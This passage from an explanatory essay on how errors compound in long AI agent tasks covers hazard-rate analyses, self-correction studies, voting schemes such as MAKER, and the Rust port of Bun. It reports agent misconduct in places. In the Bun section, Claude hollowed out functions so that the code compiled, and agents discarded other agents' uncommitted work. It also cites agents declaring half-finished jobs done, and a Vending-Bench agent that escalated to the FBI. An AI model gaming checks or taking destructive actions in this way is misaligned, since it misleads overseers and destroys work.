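Zhao applied the test to both of METR's public releases, the TH1.0 suite and the newer TH1.1. Showing a falling hazard would require a model's 95% interval to lie entirely above a factor of two, and no model's did in any of the main analyses. Zhao points out that this doesn't rule out a falling hazard.

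For the strongest models, the results instead suggest a rising hazard. In Zhao's fits, the five TH1.0 models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes had factors between about 1.2 and 1.35, with every interval below the two that a constant hazard predicts. These figures compare only runs that METR started at different times, because runs launched together might all fail from the same technical fault. In a preprint that Zhao cites, Merlet Echavarría analyzed groups of four runs instead of two in the same data. Under a constant hazard, the 50% horizon for succeeding four times out of four should be a quarter of the ordinary one, but on average it was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 or 2.4.

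The TH1.1 result is less stable. When Zhao compared all pairs of runs, nine of the ten strongest models had intervals below two. Comparing only runs from different times left enough data for five of those models, three of which had intervals below two. When Zhao included only tasks that people had actually timed, none of the ten models had an interval below two. This restriction also weakened the TH1.0 result, to three models out of five. Zhao has not identified why the source of the human times matters so much.

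All of this depends on assumptions that the data can't verify:

- Runs of the same task are independent once the task's difficulty is fixed. Using runs from different times helps, but it doesn't remove a fault that persists across all of them.
- The spread of difficulty is the same at every task length.
- METR's decisions about which tasks to rerun, and which runs to discard, had nothing to do with how the agent was doing.
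- Success really follows a log-logistic curve. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is a reason to doubt this, although most of the intervals for the strongest models stayed below two when Zhao dropped tasks under eight minutes.
- A task that takes a person 30 minutes behaves like the first 30 minutes of a longer task. Without this, the test says nothing about what happens *during* a task.

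The last of these is probably the hardest to accept, since METR never observes the same task at two lengths. If it is false, a factor below two only means that the difficulty of tasks grows faster than the time they take a human. This could happen because longer tasks tend to involve ideas that shorter ones never need.

If an agent always solved some tasks and never solved others, succeeding twice would be no harder than succeeding once, so the factor would be even more extreme, at exactly one. On Zhao's test this would look like an extremely steep rise in the hazard, even though no errors were accumulating. The strongest models' low factors could therefore come from compounding errors or from a fairly sharp line between what a model can and can't do.

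Zhao's paper is also very recent, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding, although Zhao reports personally checking the proofs and results. The estimates for particular models could easily change. The argument about mixtures is much better supported because it rests on classical results in statistics and doesn't depend on METR's data.

### From a success rate back to a single step

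The same difficulty arises in working backwards from the Manchester trip to an agent's accuracy per action. Suppose an agent completes 36% of twenty-action trips. It may have a 95% chance of getting each action right, on every trip. Or it may always complete the same 36% of trips and always fail the others, perhaps because they all involve a fare rule it misunderstands. Taking the twentieth root of 36% gives 95% in both cases, but in the second case that number doesn't describe any action the agent takes. Booking each trip twice would distinguish the two cases, since the first agent would succeed both times on 13% of trips and the second on 36%.

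METR's agents seem to fall somewhere between these extremes. They succeed less often on longer tasks, but runs at the same task have the same outcome more often than they would if success depended only on the time a task takes humans and independent luck. These results are consistent with compounding errors, but they don't establish a fixed failure rate per step or show whether the rate rises or falls during a task.

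To find that out, researchers would need to give agents the same task at several lengths and run each version many times, as Zhao recommends. For the trip, they would ask for the outbound flight alone, then all three flights, then the flights and both hotels. Zhao also suggests planting errors in some runs, which would help separate the effect of a mistake on later steps from the difficulty of those steps.

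## How one mistake leads to others

The agent's only mistake in the Manchester trip was holding the Marrakesh flight for the 14th, but that mistake could easily have led to more. The agent might have copied the 14th into its hotel search, so that the room in Marrakesh also started a day late. The airline's site might have returned a warning that the agent rarely sees and handles badly. Once the log contained several careless entries, the model might have produced more, since a language model learns to continue a text in the way it began. In each case the chance of an error depends on what went wrong earlier, but pⁿ assumes that it doesn't.

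The eighth action has already ruined the trip, but later errors can still make the result worse and harder to fix. A hotel date that matches the wrong flight is also harder to spot than one that conflicts with it.

### Planting errors in a model's history

To find out whether errors cause further errors, researchers can plant some and see what follows. Sinha and colleagues did this with a very simple task. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. On each turn they supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The words served as the plan and the dictionary as the knowledge, so the model only had to carry the plan out. (Some failures were of a duller kind. In roughly a tenth of samples, the model broke the required answer format.)

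The first models they tested were from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance wouldn't have fallen below half until the 69th turn. Larger models lasted for more turns, although the task needed no knowledge that the smaller ones lacked. Models that only had to look up numbers, or only had to add two of them, stayed nearly perfect over long runs, so neither operation on its own was the problem.

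A wrong total makes every later total wrong, so Sinha and colleagues scored each turn separately. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the total it had last reported, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell over successive turns.

The two likely reasons for the fall in accuracy were that the history was getting longer and that it was filling up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these effects, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. If the history contains no errors, any fall since turn 1 must come from its length. If accuracy falls further when a history of the same length contains more errors, the errors caused the additional fall.

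The experiments showed both effects. When the history contained no errors, models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, but larger models declined less, and three with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Those three still got worse as the share of planted errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*, and greater size did not reduce it. They suggest that larger models are better at picking up the pattern of a text, which helps when the earlier answers are right and hurts when they are wrong.

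Reasoning before answering removed the effect in one family of models. Qwen3's "thinking" versions, trained to reason before they answer, were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. The training may have made them aim at correct answers rather than likely continuations. The software also deleted their old reasoning after each turn, which may have helped them treat each turn separately. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models never referred back to their earlier answers, so they must have been working out the total again from the words. An agent booking a trip can't ignore its earlier actions in this way, because the flight it put on hold is still on hold.

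Gemma3 models prompted to write out their reasoning still did worse after a history with more errors. But reasoning greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four additions without it, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed more than 100. With at least 80% accuracy, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120 numbers, Grok 4 384 and Claude Sonnet 4 432, all far fewer than GPT-5.

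Sinha and colleagues also tried some fixes for self-conditioning:

- They told models to recheck the previous total on every turn. Gemma3 improved at first, but the checks filled its context window sooner and its accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3's thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself.
- They showed the model only its most recent turns. This helped a lot, and a shorter window helped more. But it works because the latest total contains everything the model needs. A travel agent that forgot its early turns might forget the budget.
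- They took a majority vote among several answers, which helped only slightly.

The evidence that self-conditioning matters outside this task is much weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks, looking for agents that repeated or built on earlier mistakes. They judged that this happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistant questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). But an agent would also do this if it relied on one wrong fact or couldn't find another approach, and nobody planted errors in these runs to separate those causes from self-conditioning. The experiment is convincing for models that answer immediately, but it gives some reason to think the effect is small for agents that reason before each action.

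### Leaving the expert's path

Researchers in robotics met the problem of errors leading to errors long before there were language-model agents. In *imitation learning*, a program learns to copy an expert, for example by learning to steer from recordings of a good driver. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the expected cost of the program's mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as follows:

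J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost over T steps, where each step costs at most 1. The error rate ε is the chance that the learner acts differently from the expert, measured only in situations the expert reaches.

That last condition causes the trouble, because recordings of a good driver mostly show the car in the middle of its lane. If the learner drifts onto the verge, it is in a situation the recordings never covered, and it may keep making mistakes for the rest of the drive. It has T chances to make its first mistake, each with a probability of about ε, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most about T²ε.

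Suppose a learner has a 0.1% chance of error at each step until its first mistake, then errs on every step afterwards. Over 100 steps it makes 4.9 errors on average, compared with 0.1 if its errors were independent. Over 200 steps it makes about 19, nearly four times as many. But its chance of completing 100 steps without an error, pⁿ, is 90% whether or not its errors are independent. The quadratic result therefore describes how much damage the failed runs do, which an all-or-nothing score ignores.

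This growth rate is also a worst case. Total error does grow this fast on some tasks, but Ross and colleagues showed that it grows no faster than in proportion to the task's length if the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps and the learner has a low error rate in the situations its own actions lead to. To achieve that low error rate, they let the learner take control, asked the expert what to do at each point it reached, and added the answers to the training data.

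Later theoretical results are more mixed. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) found that letting the learner question the expert doesn't help in the worst case. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) noted that nobody could improve on the increase from ε to T²ε for plain copying, so it looked for improvements that use the structure of the task or change how the learner gets its data.

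The most important limit on this quadratic growth comes from Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. They considered an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, and a learner that applies one rule at every step. If training penalizes the learner according to how low a probability it gave the expert's action, then for a given number of demonstrations, the gap between the learner's score and the expert's grows only in proportion to the task's length. The gap doesn't grow at all if the maximum total score stays fixed as the task gets longer. In their tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, making the task longer did not make the learner do worse relative to the expert. If the expert acts partly at random, quadratic growth is unavoidable in general, although it disappears when mistakes are recoverable in roughly the sense above.

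Errors can grow even faster when actions are continuous quantities, such as a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that they can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system. Training on demonstrations that cover enough situations prevents this.

None of these theorems gives a rate for an agent that books flights, but they suggest that it matters a great deal whether the agent can undo a wrong hold and whether its training included enough wrong holds for it to know how.

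### Editing a document and changing it back

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), a study by Microsoft researchers, measured accumulated damage in more ordinary work. The researchers collected real documents from 52 kinds of professional work, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. They gave a model an edit to make and then an instruction to reverse it. In one case, the model split a charity's ledger into a file for each expense category, then merged the files back into one ledger in date order. Perfect edits would restore the original, so the researchers could measure the damage without writing the correct answer to each edit.

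They chained ten of these round trips, making 20 edits. The model began each edit in a new session without its earlier replies, so errors could pass from one edit to the next only through the document. A separate scoring program for each kind of document compared the result with the original. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, but rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg doesn't.

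All 19 models damaged the documents. On average, the documents lost 50% of their score over 20 edits, and those edited by the best three models lost about 25%. The scores are on the researchers' own scales, so a 25% loss doesn't mean that a quarter of the words were wrong. Python code was the only field where most models did almost no damage.

Laban and colleagues attribute about 80% of the damage to sudden losses, in which the score fell by at least ten points in a single round trip. Stronger models made about as many small errors as weaker ones, but had these sudden losses later and less often. Their damage was also harder to see because it was mostly altered content, whereas weaker models tended to delete content.

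The title and abstract give the impression of damage that feeds on itself. The scores don't show that. If each round trip preserved the same share of the document as the first one did, the models would have ended up with the scores in the third column, but all of them did better:

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits at that rate | Actual score after 20 edits | Runs with a sudden loss |
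|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 55 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 56 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 39 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 41 | 48.3 | 72% |

The sudden losses follow the same pattern. GPT-5.4 had one in 14% of first round trips. If every round trip had carried the same independent 14% risk, 78% of its runs would have had at least one sudden loss by the end, but only 55% did. When the researchers extended some runs to 100 edits, the damage continued but slowed.

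This doesn't prove that errors never led to other errors. Some documents and edits are probably much harder than others, which makes the average risk appear to fall, as it does in METR's data. A model also can't lose the same ledger entry twice, and most documents had fewer than ten possible edits, so the edits repeated. But "compounding" here means that damage accumulates, and the study shows no sign that it accelerates. The finding that longer documents are damaged more as editing goes on doesn't show acceleration either. For GPT-5.4, each additional 1,000 tokens added a loss of 0.7% after one round trip and 3.6% after ten, a fivefold increase over ten times as many round trips.

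Early scores were still a poor guide to later ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20 edits.

Giving four of the models tools for reading files, writing them and running code made the results slightly worse, by 6 points on average and by 3 for GPT-5.4. The researchers acknowledge that this harness was basic. Microsoft's later post, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking between steps, not a measure of task success or user experience. It adds that production systems can reduce the damage with verification and specialised tools. That is plausible, and a person who saw the ledger after each edit would catch some of the larger losses, but Microsoft offers no measurements of how much such systems help.

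### A vending machine business

Running a business is a much longer task than editing a ledger twenty times. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, February 2025) tested agents on running a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day. It had to find suppliers, order stock by email, fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash within 2,000 messages. Each of these jobs is easy, but a full run used about 25 million tokens. The score was the agent's net worth at the end.

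Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for a person who tried the task once. But it made money in only three of those runs, and in at least one it sold nothing. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907 and made money in four runs out of five, but every model had runs that went badly wrong.

In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, so its attempts to stock the machine failed. It wrongly concluded that ten days without sales would end the simulation, searched for a support team that didn't exist, and announced that it was closing the business. When the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI. Waiting for the delivery would have solved the original problem, but this small error made everything the agent tried seem to confirm that something was broken.

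Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these collapses and the moment the agent's context window filled up, so running out of memory is probably not the main explanation. But five runs per model are too few to show that outcomes fall into two distinct groups. An agent that sells more can also buy more stock, which magnifies early differences, so final net worth could vary widely without one error causing another.

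All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence of how often current agents collapse. Andon Labs, which made the test, has since released a harder version, Vending-Bench 2. According to *AutoVend* (2026), it lasts a simulated year, and in its Arena, several agents compete, each running its own vending machine.

### A null model

Chen and colleagues conclude in their 2026 survey that independent compounding is "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". A null model is a simple prediction to compare results with, and such a comparison shows that the editing damage slowed down. Besides Vending-Bench, the survey cites research on coding agents. Their runs showed signs of strain before they failed, and failures clustered at the stage after the agent had found the right code. Neither should happen if every step carries the same independent risk.

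The survey goes further and says that runs either go fine or derail catastrophically, rather than degrading more gently. Its main evidence for this is Vending-Bench, which has five runs per model. Even if this is correct, the pattern is gentler in one respect, because more all-or-nothing tasks succeed than if the same number of errors were spread evenly across runs. Suppose an agent gets 2% of actions wrong until its first mistake and half of them wrong afterwards. It averages about two errors per twenty-action trip, or one in every ten actions. If each action had an independent 10% chance of error, only 12% of trips would succeed. In fact, 67% do, because most of the errors occur in trips that have already failed.

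The other third of runs go much worse than they would if errors were independent. An agent that gets one flight date wrong leaves the traveller a single booking to change, but an agent that has derailed may leave her ten. Chen and colleagues also note that nobody can yet reliably predict which runs will derail, so she has little warning even when the agent's average record is good.

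## How checking and repair stop errors from compounding

The agent that held the Marrakesh flight for the 14th never checked its work. Suppose it now compares the result of every action with the traveller's request, catches nine in ten of its mistakes, and can fix every one it catches. It still gets 5% of its actions wrong at first, but only 0.5% stay wrong, so its chance of getting the whole trip right rises from 36% to 90%.

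What compounds, then, is the rate of uncorrected error. If p is the per-step reliability and c is the share of errors that the check catches:

uncorrected error per step = (1 − p)(1 − c)

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and checking catches and repairs 90% of its errors, the chance of an uncorrected error at each step falls from 1% to 0.1%. The chance of completing 100 steps then rises from 37% to about 90%. To do as well without checking, the agent would have to make a tenth as many errors and be 99.9% reliable per step. Checking may be much easier, since reading a date off an itinerary takes less skill than planning the trip.

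### False alarms and failed repairs

Real checks are less helpful than this, because an agent can catch a mistake and fail to fix it, or "fix" something that was right. Let r be the chance that a repair works, f the chance that the check flags a correct step, and h the chance that the agent spoils a correct step after a false alarm. Then:

uncorrected error per step = (1 − p)(1 − cr) + pfh

Suppose the 99% agent still catches 90% of its errors, but only 80% of its repairs work. It also flags 5% of its correct steps and spoils a tenth of those. Its chance of completing 100 steps without an error left at the end falls from 90% to 46%. False alarms cause most of the remaining errors, adding an average of about 0.5 per run, compared with 0.28 original errors left unrepaired.

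The same check would make a better agent less reliable. An agent that gets 99.9% of steps right completes 100 steps 90% of the time without the check and 59% of the time with it, because it makes a tenth as many errors as the weaker agent but has just as many correct steps for the check to spoil. A false alarm that only makes the agent recheck its work adds time and expense but doesn't reduce accuracy.

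### Models that check their own answers

The simplest check is to ask the model to look at its answer again. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested this on 29 open-weight models without giving them any new information. One of them, Llama-3.1-70B, correctly answered 89% of a set of yes/no questions about short passages. On a second look, it corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. Because it had started with about eight times as many right answers as wrong ones, it fixed 122 errors but introduced 159.

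Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on those yes/no questions, 10 of 28 on math word problems and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and correlation. It also produced some large gains. Llama-3.1-8B went from 17% to 43% on the word problems, even though it changed 19% of its initially correct answers to wrong ones. In a separate comparison on the yes/no questions, pressing models harder to change their answers did more harm than good.

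Revising only the doubtful answers might help. Zhang trained small programs to decide, from the first answer alone, whether to ask for a second. For one model, this raised accuracy on the yes/no questions from 81% to 86%, while revising every answer lowered it to 72%. For another model, on the questions about causes, the program didn't improve accuracy, although revising every answer would have raised it from 56% to 84%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory, partly because it isn't always clear from the records that the programs were tested on new questions.

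Reconsidering an answer works better when the answer is easy to verify. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five models logic puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. Reconsidering removed about 66% of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On general reasoning and expert-knowledge questions, the share changed from right to wrong was as high as 13%. Booking a trip involves both kinds of check. A model can easily check whether the hotel dates match the flight, but judging whether the hotel suits a family with small children is more like the questions on which reconsidering turned more right answers into wrong ones.

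There is also evidence that models overlook mistakes because the mistakes are their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models handle the same error in their own output and in text from someone else, and most corrected it less often in their own. Claude Sonnet 4 had a "blind spot" of 41.4% on the paper's measure. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), the average for 14 open models was 64.5%, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. The models apparently could correct many of these errors but didn't start doing so. This is a reason to have a separate copy of the model do the checking, with the work presented as somebody else's.

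It is less clear whether stronger models are better at repairing their mistakes. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 fixed 26.8% of its own errors on a set of maths problems, while a much more accurate DeepSeek model fixed only 16.7%. Li suggests that stronger models' remaining errors are "deeper". However, the DeepSeek model got 94% of 500 problems right, so it made only about 30 errors and fixed five of them, and the difference could easily be chance. Gemini Pro, the strongest model in Stav and colleagues' tests, usually gained less from a second look than the others, perhaps because it had already checked its answer while reasoning.

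Many of the models in these studies are small or fairly old, and the newest ones may be better at correcting themselves. Still, *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) concludes from earlier research that when self-correction works, the signal typically comes from outside the model. Chen and colleagues also found that unaided self-correction doesn't reliably improve reasoning. For the Manchester trip, an outside signal is easy to get. An agent that retrieves its itinerary can check the date against the airline's record instead of relying on its own memory of the booking.

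### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Even if an agent has no way to tell which answer is wrong, it can produce several answers and go with the majority. The idea dates back at least to the mathematician John von Neumann's 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (published in 1956), in which he asked how a computer made of error-prone vacuum tubes, or a brain made of error-prone neurons, could be reliable.

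He began with three copies of a machine and a component that outputs whatever most of them output. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability η (eta), independently of the others, and the vote-counting component itself fails with probability ε. The result is wrong with probability:

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If three copies of a component are each independently wrong 5% of the time, and the counter that tallies their votes never fails, the majority is wrong 0.7% of the time. If the counter fails 1% of the time, that rises to 1.7%. A voting system can't be more reliable than its last component, which here is the counter. If counters fail more than one time in six, repeated rounds of voting raise the error rate until the output is no better than a coin toss.

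Von Neumann proved that a version of this could control errors in any circuit if each component failed less than 0.73% of the time. But each additional layer of computation roughly tripled the number of components, so a calculation 160 layers deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ of them. His more practical design carried each signal on a bundle of wires instead of one. After every operation, a "restoring organ" brought the wires back towards agreement, removing stray errors before the next operation could add to them.

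Von Neumann's construction still needed a lot of extra hardware. He estimated that a machine with 2,500 vacuum tubes, built from components that failed one time in 200, would need 14,000 wires in place of every single wire to run for eight hours between errors. Using 25% more wires than that would make it about 1,600 times more reliable. Gacs's *Self correcting two dimensional arrays* puts the general requirement on the order of N log N unreliable components to do the work of N perfect ones, so the number of copies of each part grows much more slowly than the machine.

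The design also needs errors to be independent, so von Neumann shuffled the wires in each bundle between operations. Otherwise, the same components would keep receiving the same faulty signals, and the machine could preserve a mistake instead of removing it.

### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied voting to language models with a system called MAKER. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. In earlier tests, reasoning models usually managed five or six disks and failed almost completely beyond that. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

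MAKER does three things:

1. *It splits the task into single moves.* Each call to the model receives the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the new position. It never sees a long history, so its earlier mistakes can't fill up its context and lead to others.
2. *It votes on every move.* The software asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer has k more votes than any other, then passes that answer on.
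3. *It throws away suspect answers.* If a response is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, the software discards it and asks again, without trying to rescue an answer from it.

To work out how often the vote goes wrong, Meyerson and colleagues assume the worst case, in which all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. The right answer then wins with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). If all n moves must be right, the chance of success is:

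(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ⁿ

With k = 1, the first vote decides and this reduces to pⁿ. For the 20-disk puzzle, the formula gives these chances of a perfect solution:

| Reliability of one vote (p) | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | effectively 0 | effectively 0 | 0.03% | 65% |
| 99% | effectively 0 | 34% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 99.9% | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

A longer task needs only a slightly larger k. At 99% reliability, raising k by one makes the vote about 99 times less likely to go wrong, so MAKER could attempt a task about 99 times as long with the same chance of success. The required k therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, n, and the total computation grows in proportion to n ln n, much like the size of von Neumann's construction. When p is high, the average number of votes per move is only a little more than k.

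This works only because the task is split into single moves. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves, each with a 99% chance of being right, only about one response in 23,000 would be entirely right. The software would have to collect a huge number of responses before enough of them matched, which by the formula would cost more than 10,000 times as much as using single moves.

Meyerson and colleagues ran the full puzzle with k = 3 and GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap model that answers without a separate reasoning stage. All 1,048,575 moves were correct. They had chosen k to give at least a 95% chance of success, which one perfect run can't confirm. But the share of moves still undecided after each round of voting fell exponentially, as the theory predicted.

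In the same run, responses up to about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in 1,000, while longer ones were wrong about one time in ten. Discarding the long responses didn't lower the average error rate much, because they were rare. It helped more by reducing the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, which happened more often than it would have if errors were independent. A few moves were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds to settle.

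MAKER has an advantage over von Neumann's machine because ordinary software counts the votes and almost never miscounts. With a perfect counter, any p above 50% is enough in principle. But if p is below 50% and the wrong votes agree, voting makes errors more likely. At p = 40% and k = 3, the right answer wins only 23% of the time.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a few lines of code can solve the Towers of Hanoi, but say they wanted to find out whether errors could be kept under control over a very long run. A more serious limitation is that they gave the model the strategy in advance. Each move was then a small problem with one right answer, unlike the steps in most long tasks. They have also had models vote on how to divide up a problem, with promising early results in multiplying large numbers.

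### Payments, deleted files and wrong goals

Checking and voting help if there is a way to tell a right step from a wrong one, the agent can undo its errors or catch them before acting, repeated attempts don't share the same mistake, and the original plan is right. Many ordinary tasks meet only some of these conditions.

Mistaken purchases are the clearest example of errors that are hard to undo. Suppose that five of the twenty actions in the trip are non-refundable purchases, and that the agent checks each action only after taking it. If it catches and repairs 90% of its mistakes on the other fifteen actions but none on the purchases, its chance of getting the trip right is 72%, compared with 90% if it could repair purchases at the same rate.

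Voting still works for payments if it happens before the payment, as MAKER's voting happens before each move. The agent could draft the purchase several times, compare the drafts and pay only if they agree. It could also ask the traveller first. How easily an action can be undone also often depends on the safeguards around it, such as a backup from which a deleted file can be restored.

Mistakes that every draft shares are harder to deal with. Suppose the flight to Marrakesh leaves at twenty past midnight, so a traveller who says "the night of the 13th" needs a ticket dated the 14th. If the model consistently misses this, every draft will have the wrong date and voting won't catch it. If errors were independent, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would, with k = 3, get the whole trip right 99.7% of the time. But if one percentage point of its 5% error rate comes from shared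 mistakes, no amount of voting can raise its chance of getting the whole trip right above 82%. Using a different model, rewording the request or checking the departure time on the airline's site might expose the mistake.

Checking each action against the plan won't reveal a mistake in the plan itself. If the agent decides at the start that the £1,500 budget covers only the flights, it can book every flight and hotel as planned and still overspend. Chen and colleagues' list of typical agent failures on long tasks includes quietly drifting from the original goal and declaring a half-finished job done. The agent is more likely to notice its mistake if it checks its work against the traveller's original request instead of its own notes, but that only helps if the request is clear.

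### Half a million lines in eleven days

A large software project from 2026 shows most of this in practice. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program for running and packaging JavaScript, and wrote it in a language called Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used Anthropic's Claude to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. The work took 11 days, from 3 to 14 May, with about 64 copies of Claude running at once at the peak, and would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. His account isn't independent, because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

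The project would have had no chance if every line had to be right the first time. Sumner says that none of the code worked when Claude finished writing it, and at one stage the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents used as a list of things to fix. Two other copies of Claude reviewed the changes. They saw only the changes, not the reasoning behind them, and were told to assume the code was wrong. This avoids the problem of a model overlooking errors in its own output. One reviewer found that new code the compiler had accepted would free the same memory twice.

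Bun's tests then checked whether the program still behaved as it had before. They were written in TypeScript, not Zig, so the same tests could run on the new version. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23, and Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all six platforms. He reports that the agents skipped or deleted none of the tests, and that he confirmed by hand that the tests were running. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) says the tests were crucial in making the new version possible.

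The tests gave the agents an outside check that they could run as often as they liked to find what was still broken. They also gave Sumner a reason to trust a change of over a million lines that he couldn't read in full. But nobody tried the same port without the tests, so we don't know how much they contributed compared with the compiler, the reviewers or Sumner himself. He spent about three hours planning the translation with Claude before it began, tried the process on three files first, and watched the agents for most of the 11 days. The old program also served as an unusually complete plan, because it already showed most of what the new one should do.

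Repair doesn't work well for several of these failures. Early on, agents sharing the same files ran commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted work, including other agents' work. Sumner forbade the commands because no later test could recover lost work. Another time, he asked for all the code to compile, and Claude replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty ones. The code then compiled, but those functions did nothing. Sumner stopped this by telling the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

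The tests also missed some errors. Sumner counts 19 known regressions, things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one, all since fixed. In one, a placeholder value that Claude had left in the code lowered the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that some real projects reached. In another, a function call that ran in both the developer and finished versions in Zig ran only in the developer version in Rust. Nobody knows how many errors the agents made, so the 19 regressions aren't enough to calculate c.

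These errors were tolerable in the port because software can be corrected after it is in use. The port does seem to have been in real use. Willison found a version of Bun that hadn't yet had a full release in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which supports Sumner's statement that the tool had switched to the Rust version. Projects with weaker tests have less protection against errors. Chen and colleagues cite research on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix reported bugs in real software, showing that a substantial share of the apparent successes came from weak tests or from solutions that had leaked into the models' training data. When tests are weak, an agent can keep repairing its work until every test passes and still leave the bug in place.

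## Why false claims need not sink a persuasive case

An agent needs tests and checks because its later steps may depend on an earlier step it got wrong. Most claims in the case for insulating older houses don't depend on each other in this way. If the payback time given for the foreign scheme is wrong, that doesn't affect whether the claims about heating bills and winter illness are true, and a reader who worries about winter illness may never think about the payback time.

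The simplest model of such a message gives each claim its own effect on the reader and adds the effects up:

shift = a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ

Here a₁ is how many points the first claim moves the reader, a₂ is how many the second moves her, and so on. In the example, twenty claims moved the reader from 45 to 55, so suppose each added half a point. If the false payback time adds nothing, the message still moves her by 9.5 points. If she spots the mistake and it subtracts two points, she still moves by 7.5. To cancel out the other nineteen claims, the mistake would have to subtract 9.5 points, nineteen times what a typical claim adds.

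A false claim can add as much to a persuasive message as a true one if the reader believes it. When an AI agent is booking a trip, by contrast, holding a flight for the wrong day never helps to complete the task.

The claims' effects no longer simply add together if the claims depend on each other, or if a reader who catches one false claim stops believing the rest.

### Nearly half a million claims

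The largest body of evidence on this comes from the 2025 experiments with 19 models. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims from about 91,000 persuasive conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and 81% scored above 50, the threshold for counting as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers reviewed 198 of the messages, and their results correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy. All 198 messages came from a single model, though, so the check is weaker evidence for the other 18.

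The researchers gave the model one of eight prompts at random. Some were instructions to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or ask about her views before arguing. Another was to present plenty of facts and evidence, and the plainest was only to be as persuasive as possible. The facts prompt worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain prompt. Prompts that led to more claims generally also led to more persuasion. Each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.30 points (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38).

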